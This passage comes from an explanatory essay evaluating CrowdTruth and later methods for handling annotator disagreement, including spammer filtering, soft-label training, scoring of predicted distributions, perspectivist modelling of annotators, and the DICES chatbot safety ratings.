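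The sceptical reviewer also thought that majority vote was "penalized 'by design'", partly because of a mistaken belief that it could return only one answer per item, when the researchers allowed several. But majority vote was bound to have low recall on the open-ended tasks, because few keywords reach half the votes when workers write their own.

The reviewer also objected to how the correct labels were chosen, since only one of the paper's authors had decided who was right where crowd and experts disagreed. The reviewer asked whether the authors were more reliable than the experts, or whether the experts were not fully expert. Another reviewer of the paper by Dumitrache and colleagues would have excluded highly ambiguous cases. That would have been cleaner, but it would again have removed the items that matter most to CrowdTruth.

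In June 2018, a reviewer asked Dumitrache and colleagues for a comparison that used only the experts' labels as the standard. They added it, and the reviewers of the next version recommended acceptance. All the F1 scores were lower in this comparison. CrowdTruth still beat majority vote on news events and sounds, but majority vote did essentially as well on the medical sentences. The tweets were not tested this way because no expert had labelled them.

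Dumitrache and colleagues present this as evidence that their choice of correct labels had not favoured CrowdTruth. For the medical task I read it the other way, because a lead of 0.06 vanished once the author's decisions no longer counted. Errors in the students' labels could explain some of this, since noise in test labels tends to shrink the measured difference between two methods. The experts are also an imperfect standard for news events. They followed strict grammatical rules about what counts as an event, while the workers had loose instructions, so some of the crowd's "errors" on that test are differences of definition.

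### Choosing a threshold in practice

For projects without trusted labels, Dumitrache and colleagues offer only rough guidance. In open-ended tasks, they would set the threshold as low as possible and rely on the required explanations to keep spammers out. In closed tasks, higher thresholds worked better. They suggest raising the threshold for difficult tasks and lowering it for subjective ones, which leaves it unclear how to set it for a task that is both. They also admit that difficulty and subjectivity are hard to measure.

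A safer approach is to have trusted annotators label a sample of items, choose the threshold on half of it, and test that threshold on the other half. Tuning a threshold for plain vote share in the same way needs no extra labels, and would show whether the CrowdTruth score performs well enough to justify its complexity.

The best threshold also depends on what the labels are for. In the medical relation study, Dumitrache and colleagues got the most accurate labels at 0.7 for CAUSES and 0.6 for TREATS, but the best classifiers at 0.5 for both. They think the lower threshold helped by giving the classifier more positive examples. Someone whose software accepts weights or probabilities may be able to use the scores directly, without choosing a threshold. CrowdTruth's developers would prefer this in the long run.

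### A simulation with known answers

McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, simulated the workers to avoid arguments over correct labels. Every item had one true label, and every simulated worker had a fixed accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 99% in the high-expertise settings and from about the level of guessing to 80% in the low-expertise settings. The simulations used 3 to 40 workers and 2 to 20 answer options, with ten runs per setting.

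The researchers compared CrowdTruth 2.0 with majority vote and with expectation maximisation, which the sceptical journal reviewer had suggested as an alternative. Expectation maximisation estimates how often each worker mistakes one label for another, uses those estimates to infer the true labels, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing.

With high-expertise workers, CrowdTruth significantly beat majority vote in 3 of 70 settings, about what chance could produce. With low-expertise workers it did so in 55 of 420, or 13%, which is too many to be chance. Expectation maximisation did about equally well, beating majority vote in 5 of the 70 high-expertise settings and 59 of the 420 low-expertise ones. Expectation maximisation helped most with two or three answer options, and CrowdTruth with five or seven. Neither helped much with fewer than ten workers, and with three workers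 and two options CrowdTruth gave exactly the same labels as majority vote. Majority vote was never clearly better, so CrowdTruth rarely did harm.

These counts probably understate the advantage, because there were only ten runs and the significance test did not account for all three methods receiving the same simulated answers. More importantly, the simulated items were unambiguous and equally hard, and the workers' errors were random, so there were no real differences between items for CrowdTruth's item quality score to detect. McCluskey and colleagues also took the highest-scoring option for each item instead of using the low thresholds that helped CrowdTruth in the four-task study. Under these conditions, weighting workers by agreement gave a modest benefit in recovering a single true answer.

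### Removing known spammers

The worker quality score is also used to identify spammers, workers who answer without doing the task. Wohlgenannt noted in his review of Dumitrache and colleagues that the four-task paper described a spam filter but did not evaluate it. Soberon, Aroyo and colleagues had earlier reported an accuracy of 0.88 for removing spammers, in *Content and Behaviour Based Metrics for Crowd Truth* (2013). Aroyo and Welty cited that work in 2015 and described the worker measures as more than 90% effective.

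An accuracy of 0.88 is hard to judge without knowing how many of the workers were spammers. If 12% were, a filter that removed nobody would also classify 88% of the workers correctly.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) made that comparison explicit in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers from several kinds of evidence, including attention checks. In DICES-350, the chatbot safety ratings that Pandita and colleagues used, 123 raters answered on a three-point scale, and 19 were spammers. In a survey about working conditions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, 207 workers answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 were spammers. A method that removed nobody would therefore classify 85% of the people correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second.

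The researchers ranked the annotators by worker quality score and removed them starting with the lowest scores. They repeated this using each annotator's average kappa, and again using MACE, a statistical model that estimates how likely each annotator is to answer properly. As a control, they removed annotators at random.

On DICES-350, removing people by CrowdTruth's score soon made accuracy worse than removing nobody, as did removing them at random. Kappa and MACE improved accuracy slightly, but only when they removed a few people, and they did best when removing 2% to 4%. On the survey, no method ever beat removing nobody.

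CrowdTruth also narrowed the spread of answers more than the other methods did. Fleisig and colleagues measured the spread with standard deviation and with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and high when answers are spread evenly over the options. On DICES-350, the average rating of each conversation also drifted away from the average among genuine annotators, and it drifted fastest under CrowdTruth. The filter was removing genuine annotators who disagreed, which the example of the lone dissenter showed the formulas could do.

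Most spammers could not be distinguished from other people by their answers. The ones who did stand out, mainly in DICES-350, tended to give the same answer over and over. This can make them look more reliable than honest annotators. Suppose that honest annotators each call 60% of conversations safe, but choose them independently. Two of them will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while someone who always clicks "safe" will agree with each of them 60% of the time.

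Tests with artificial spammers fit this explanation. When Fleisig and colleagues added spammers who clicked at random, CrowdTruth, kappa and MACE detected them better than the baseline of removing nobody. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE detected all of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where the most common answer was the same for most questions.

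It is unclear how far this contradicts the earlier success rates. As the title of their paper suggests, Soberon and colleagues considered workers' behaviour as well as the content of their answers, whereas the 2025 tests used answers alone. Both newer datasets also ask for opinions, while medical relation extraction includes clear sentences such as the typhus one, where every worker chose TREATS and a careless answer would be easy to spot. Rating scales may put CrowdTruth at a further disadvantage, because its cosine measure treats a 5 and a 6 as complete disagreement if each point on the scale is a separate option.

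Two datasets are not many, and their spammer labels may contain mistakes. Still, I would not use the worker quality score alone to exclude people from a subjective task. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their answers, and suggest adding other evidence, such as time spent on the task and test questions with known answers. They considered 22 datasets but could use only these two, often because nobody had kept the spammers' answers. The data behind the 2013 figure of 0.88 has also been lost, so nobody can check how that filter would have compared with removing no one.

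## Deciding what to do with the disagreement that remains

Even after spammers are removed, careful annotators will have given different answers on some items, and the project team has to decide how to store those answers and what to train on. Researchers working on this problem often cite Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article, but mostly for the claim that disagreement is signal, and then use other methods. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, names the article as an early critique of the single ground truth, but the families of models it then describes do not rely on CrowdTruth's scores.

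### Weighting items or training on soft labels

In the medical relation study, CrowdTruth's developers turned each score into a "yes" or "no" and gave unclear sentences less influence on the classifier. The main alternative is to train the classifier on soft labels, where the target is the distribution of votes.

Suppose six of ten workers say that a sentence expresses TREATS, and a classifier gives this a probability of p. If the label is "yes" with weight w, the training penalty is −w log p. A lower weight makes the sentence matter less, but the penalty is still smallest when p is 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. If the label is a soft 0.6, the penalty is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.6, the workers' actual split.

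Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, compared many such methods on six datasets, two of photographs and four of text. The text included 975 sentences from CrowdTruth's medical data, labelled for CAUSES. For each dataset, they trained the same model on different kinds of labels and measured how often it predicted the gold label. The last column below gives results for the model when it was trained to predict the gold label and the crowd's distribution at the same time.

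| Accuracy (%) | Median labels per item | Gold | Majority vote | Soft | Gold and soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 5 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 90.1 |
| New or already mentioned things | 10 | – | 90.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Medical CAUSES | 15 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 85.4 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 10 | 61.4 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| Photos of places (LabelMe) | 3 | 97.2 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 96.8 |
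| Photos of objects (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 62.3 |

(The second dataset had no gold labels for training, so its last column uses labels that the MACE model computed from the crowd's answers.)

Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels work best when a large dataset has many good judgments per item, and that otherwise a combination of gold and soft labels generally works best if models are tested against gold labels. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than one might expect. Combining the two was significantly better than using gold labels alone only for part-of-speech tagging, and it was slightly but significantly worse on LabelMe.

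The case for using soft labels alone comes mainly from CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels per image and whose creators had removed annotators with an accuracy below 75%. Even there, the lead of 66.5 over 65.6 depends on the formula used to turn votes into a distribution. Dividing each count by the total gave 66.5. Softmax, the other common formula, gave 65.5; it assigns a little probability to options nobody chose. Uma and colleagues reported the result from whichever formula did better on each dataset.

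Another method, which treats each vote as a separate training example, reached 68.5 on CIFAR-10H, a clearer improvement over gold labels. But on this dataset it minimises the same penalty as training on soft labels, apart from a constant factor, so the two-point gap between the two methods presumably comes from details of the training. Some of the lead over gold labels may come from them too.

Uma and colleagues also trained a newer classifier on CrowdTruth's labels with and without the weights, a comparison that Dumitrache and colleagues had left out of the medical relation study. The weights slightly lowered accuracy and F1. Without them, CrowdTruth's labels gave an F1 of 0.76, against 0.65 for majority vote and 0.66 for soft labels. This is probably the best result for CrowdTruth from outside the project. But only CrowdTruth had a tuned threshold, and the two methods tied on accuracy,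 at 75.2%.

On the other datasets, the nearest equivalent was to weight items by how much annotators agreed. This raised accuracy by five points on LabelMe and changed it by less than one point on the rest. Throwing out the contested items was usually worse than either. On the tweets, it cut the gold-trained model's accuracy from 89% to 80%.

When Uma and colleagues measured how closely each model matched the crowd's distribution, the ranking largely reversed, and models that had learned from the crowd beat those trained on gold labels alone. They regard this as arguably their main result. It is an expected result, since those models were trained to imitate the crowd, but it means that a team has to decide what its model should predict before it can say which labels are better.

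In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had at least three people label each of 1,482 tweets for arguments with unstated premises or conclusions. In preliminary tests, soft labels outperformed majority-vote labels, and the gains were largest on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (*What Majority Labels Hide*, 2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the dialect label each comment for sexism. Soft labels moved the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also could not reliably identify which comments were contested. With three annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A comment that divides the public evenly will often get a unanimous label by chance, so soft labels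 are a poor substitute for collecting more judgments.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Accuracy cannot show whether a model has predicted a 60–40 split. The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, in which teams compete to predict annotators' answers on the same datasets, have tried several other measures since 2021. The first two editions used cross-entropy, the same formula as the soft-label penalty above. When annotators disagree, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy above zero. If they split 60–40 and the model predicts exactly that, the score is 0.67. If they are unanimous and the model is only 90% sure, the score is 0.11, which looks much better although the prediction is worse. A dataset's average score therefore depends heavily on how much annotators disagree about its items.

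The third edition replaced cross-entropy with two distances, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025). The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, so predicting 90–10 for a 60–40 split scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and a perfect prediction scores 0. For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are on the scale. If everyone gives a rating of 5, predicting all 4s scores 1 and predicting all 1s scores 4, whereas the Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases. CrowdTruth's cosine also ignores how far apart the ratings are.

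The 2025 edition also had a second task. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper from the competition, describes it as predicting the labels of individual annotators. The score for this task is essentially the share of labels the model gets wrong.

The choice of score can change which team wins a competition. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 competition on sexism in tweets, in which six annotators labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first on single labels came between 14th and 16th when the organisers scored predicted distributions of labels.

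### Variation in the items or in the people

A soft label records how many people chose each answer but not who they were. Suppose again that ten workers always choose one answer and five always choose the other. Every item gets a soft label of two thirds to one third, the same label it would get if each item were mildly ambiguous and different people dissented each time. Losing the workers' identities doesn't matter to a dataset builder who thinks the variation lies in the items, but if it lies in the people, the soft label hides the pattern.

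In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" to cover both cases. It means plausible differences between annotators' labels, whether they arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people's views differ, or several answers are correct. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The term excludes slips of attention, which are errors. Plank's main practical request is that dataset builders release each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with information about the annotators and the annotation process.

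Researchers who call themselves perspectivists go further and model the annotators. The simplest design has a shared component that processes the item and a separate output for each annotator. This design needs many labels from each annotator. When thousands of annotators each label a few items, it is more practical to represent each annotator by a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and predict the label from the item and the embedding.

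Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence for modeling demographic groups instead of individual annotators. Political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity, but for tasks such as judging whether words are similar, demographic attributes do not consistently explain annotators' differences. Adding demographics to a model may not improve it much. Xu and Jurgens also cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model of individual annotators will partly fit this noise.

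Aroyo's later work focused less on the items being rated and more on the people rating them. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which Aroyo co-wrote, presents 1,340 chatbot conversations, in two sets of 990 and 350, with more than 2.5 million safety ratings. In the smaller set, 123 people each answered 17 questions about every conversation, which produced 731,850 ratings. The overall total is large because there were many questions as well as many raters. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes DICES as balancing its raters by demographic group and covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

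With this design, researchers can compare groups of raters on the same conversations, which they cannot do with 15 anonymous workers per sentence. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and found that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they prioritised. Majority vote would have hidden these differences. However, the DICES paper acknowledges that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and bad items. This gap is serious because spammers have already been found among the raters.

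### Why people disagree about chatbot safety

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for disagreement about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Annotators may misunderstand the task, such as by rating the user's question instead of the reply. The written policy may be unclear, as when it bans offensive language without specifying whether the ban covers quotations in a history lesson. Annotators may also hold different values. The first two reasons resemble CrowdTruth's bad worker and overlapping options, but differing values have no obvious place in its triangle of disagreement, because neither the item, the options nor the worker is at fault.

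Asking annotators to explain every rating is expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead built a simple model of each annotator from the ratings alone. They had the language model GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in an existing dataset, and reduced these to 483 concepts, such as ammunition. They then used text similarity to mark which concepts appear in each conversation, about ten on average. The model they fitted for each annotator starts from "safe" and moves towards "unsafe" as certain concepts appear. Its weights show which concepts the annotator seems to object to.

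The researchers tested the method on language models acting as annotators, where it reproduced more than 80% of the labels and recovered differences that they had planted. They then applied it to the human raters in DICES. The 80% figure is for the language models, which may well be more consistent than people. An unclear policy produces disagreements such as whether to excuse a slur because it appears in a history lesson. The version of the model with weights cannot directly represent an annotator who excuses it, because in that version a concept can only make a text look less safe.

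### Separating errors from plausible variation

Another way to find errors is to show annotators their own answers again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for 500 pairs of statements in VariErr, released in 2024. Four annotators decided whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. If someone rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake, but if they stand by it, it counts as a plausible reading even when the other three disagree.

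This is a sensible test, but it misses mistakes that people sincerely repeat. The medical experts who marked CAUSES in the hemophilia sentence would probably have confirmed it two months later. The full procedure is also laborious. It took about 7,700 judgments to check roughly 1,900 labels, although having annotators check only their own labels would have taken a quarter as many.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr to try out a statistical framework borrowed from survey research and psychology. It splits the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, passing lapses such as tiredness, and how a particular annotator reads a particular item. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, items varied more than annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30. When they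 instead defined it as a label that its own author later rejected, items hardly varied, at 0.05, while annotators varied a great deal, at 1.19.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the first definition but only about two thirds of the odds under the second. So people departed from the consensus on these items but mostly stood by their answers, as one would expect if the items have several good readings. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, though, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves.

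To decide whether a task has one shared truth or several individual ones, they modelled the chance that a judge accepts a label:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

The pair term is positive when one person accepts another's labels more often than their general habits would predict. The variances were:

| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
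| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a shared one, but their own criterion suggests otherwise. They had written that individual truths should make the labeller and pair variances far larger than the item variance, and both are far smaller. The only large personal component is the judge variance, which mostly reflects how readily people accept other people's labels, and judges can differ in that while reading the statements the same way.

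The pair variance is the best evidence for shared viewpoints, but four of the 16 pairs consist of a person judging their own labels. If people favour their own reasoning, even without recognising it, this would produce pair variance without any communities of thought. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how much annotators vary. Chew and colleagues say the diagnostic is evidence of human label variation, not proof, since two people might agree because they share a bad shortcut. A fairer reading of the table is that both items and people matter. The framework will be more useful on a dataset with many more annotators.

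### When a rule needs one answer

A platform that bans hate speech has to either keep a comment or remove it, and users can reasonably expect the same decision whoever reviews it. The label here records whether the comment breaks the rule, so an annotator who dislikes the rule should still apply it. If annotators split 60–40, either the rule is unclear or some of them have misapplied it. The platform should fix the problem and settle on one answer, because a moderator can't decide what to do from a distribution of opinions alone.

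The case for a single label is strongest when the question is what a rule requires, and much of the 2015 article does not apply there. Aroyo and Welty complained that the ACE annotators were only following a rule, but annotators answering this kind of question are supposed to follow the rule.

Perspectivists can reply that somebody has to decide what the rule means. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for outputs to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make that precise without choosing between people's values. If the platform decides by majority vote, the choice falls to whichever group supplied the most annotators. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, annotators may disagree about comments such as religious advice on how women should dress. With three annotators, adding or replacing one could change what counts as sexist, and applying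 the result uniformly would not make it fair.

But uniform decisions only require one output per comment, and the platform can still keep everyone's labels. Jury learning, a method that Xu and Jurgens describe, predicts how individual annotators would vote and lets the developer choose the panel whose votes count. Choosing the panel is still a value judgment, but anyone can see who was on it and ask how a different panel would have voted.

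So a single label is appropriate when someone responsible for the rule decides the hard cases. The perspectivist objection is strongest when a majority of whichever annotators happened to take the job decides them instead.

### How far practice has changed

Plank wrote in 2022 that aggregation was still the most widely used solution, and that most papers proposing new ways to learn from variation still tested them against single labels. Four years later, Oesterling and colleagues describe majority vote as the typical way to resolve disagreement about safety. Bazaid and Zubiaga list five earlier Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny, a subject on which people are likely to disagree. Only one of the five kept the individual annotations, and another kept only the comments on which all three annotators agreed.

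*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent review. Its co-authors include Kapania and Posada, and it is the source of the remark about a "positivistic fallacy". It covers 346 papers in which annotation was a substantial part of the work, selected from 30,897 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. ACL and NeurIPS, the main conferences on language processing and machine learning in the set, published 71% of the 30,897 papers but only 55 (16%) of the 346. Most of the other selected papers came from conferences on human-computer interaction and the ethics of technology. Munir and colleagues filtered NeurIPS papers more strictly, which exaggerates the contrast, but much of this discussion still seems to be taking place away from the conferences where most models appear.

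They argue that standard practice still treats annotators as interchangeable and disagreement as noise. They also say that people increasingly check labels proposed by a model instead of labelling items from scratch, and are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort of disagreeing with it. Agreement collected this way is weak evidence of how clear an item is, because the annotators have all seen the same answer first. A project measuring disagreement should therefore collect people's labels before showing them the model's.
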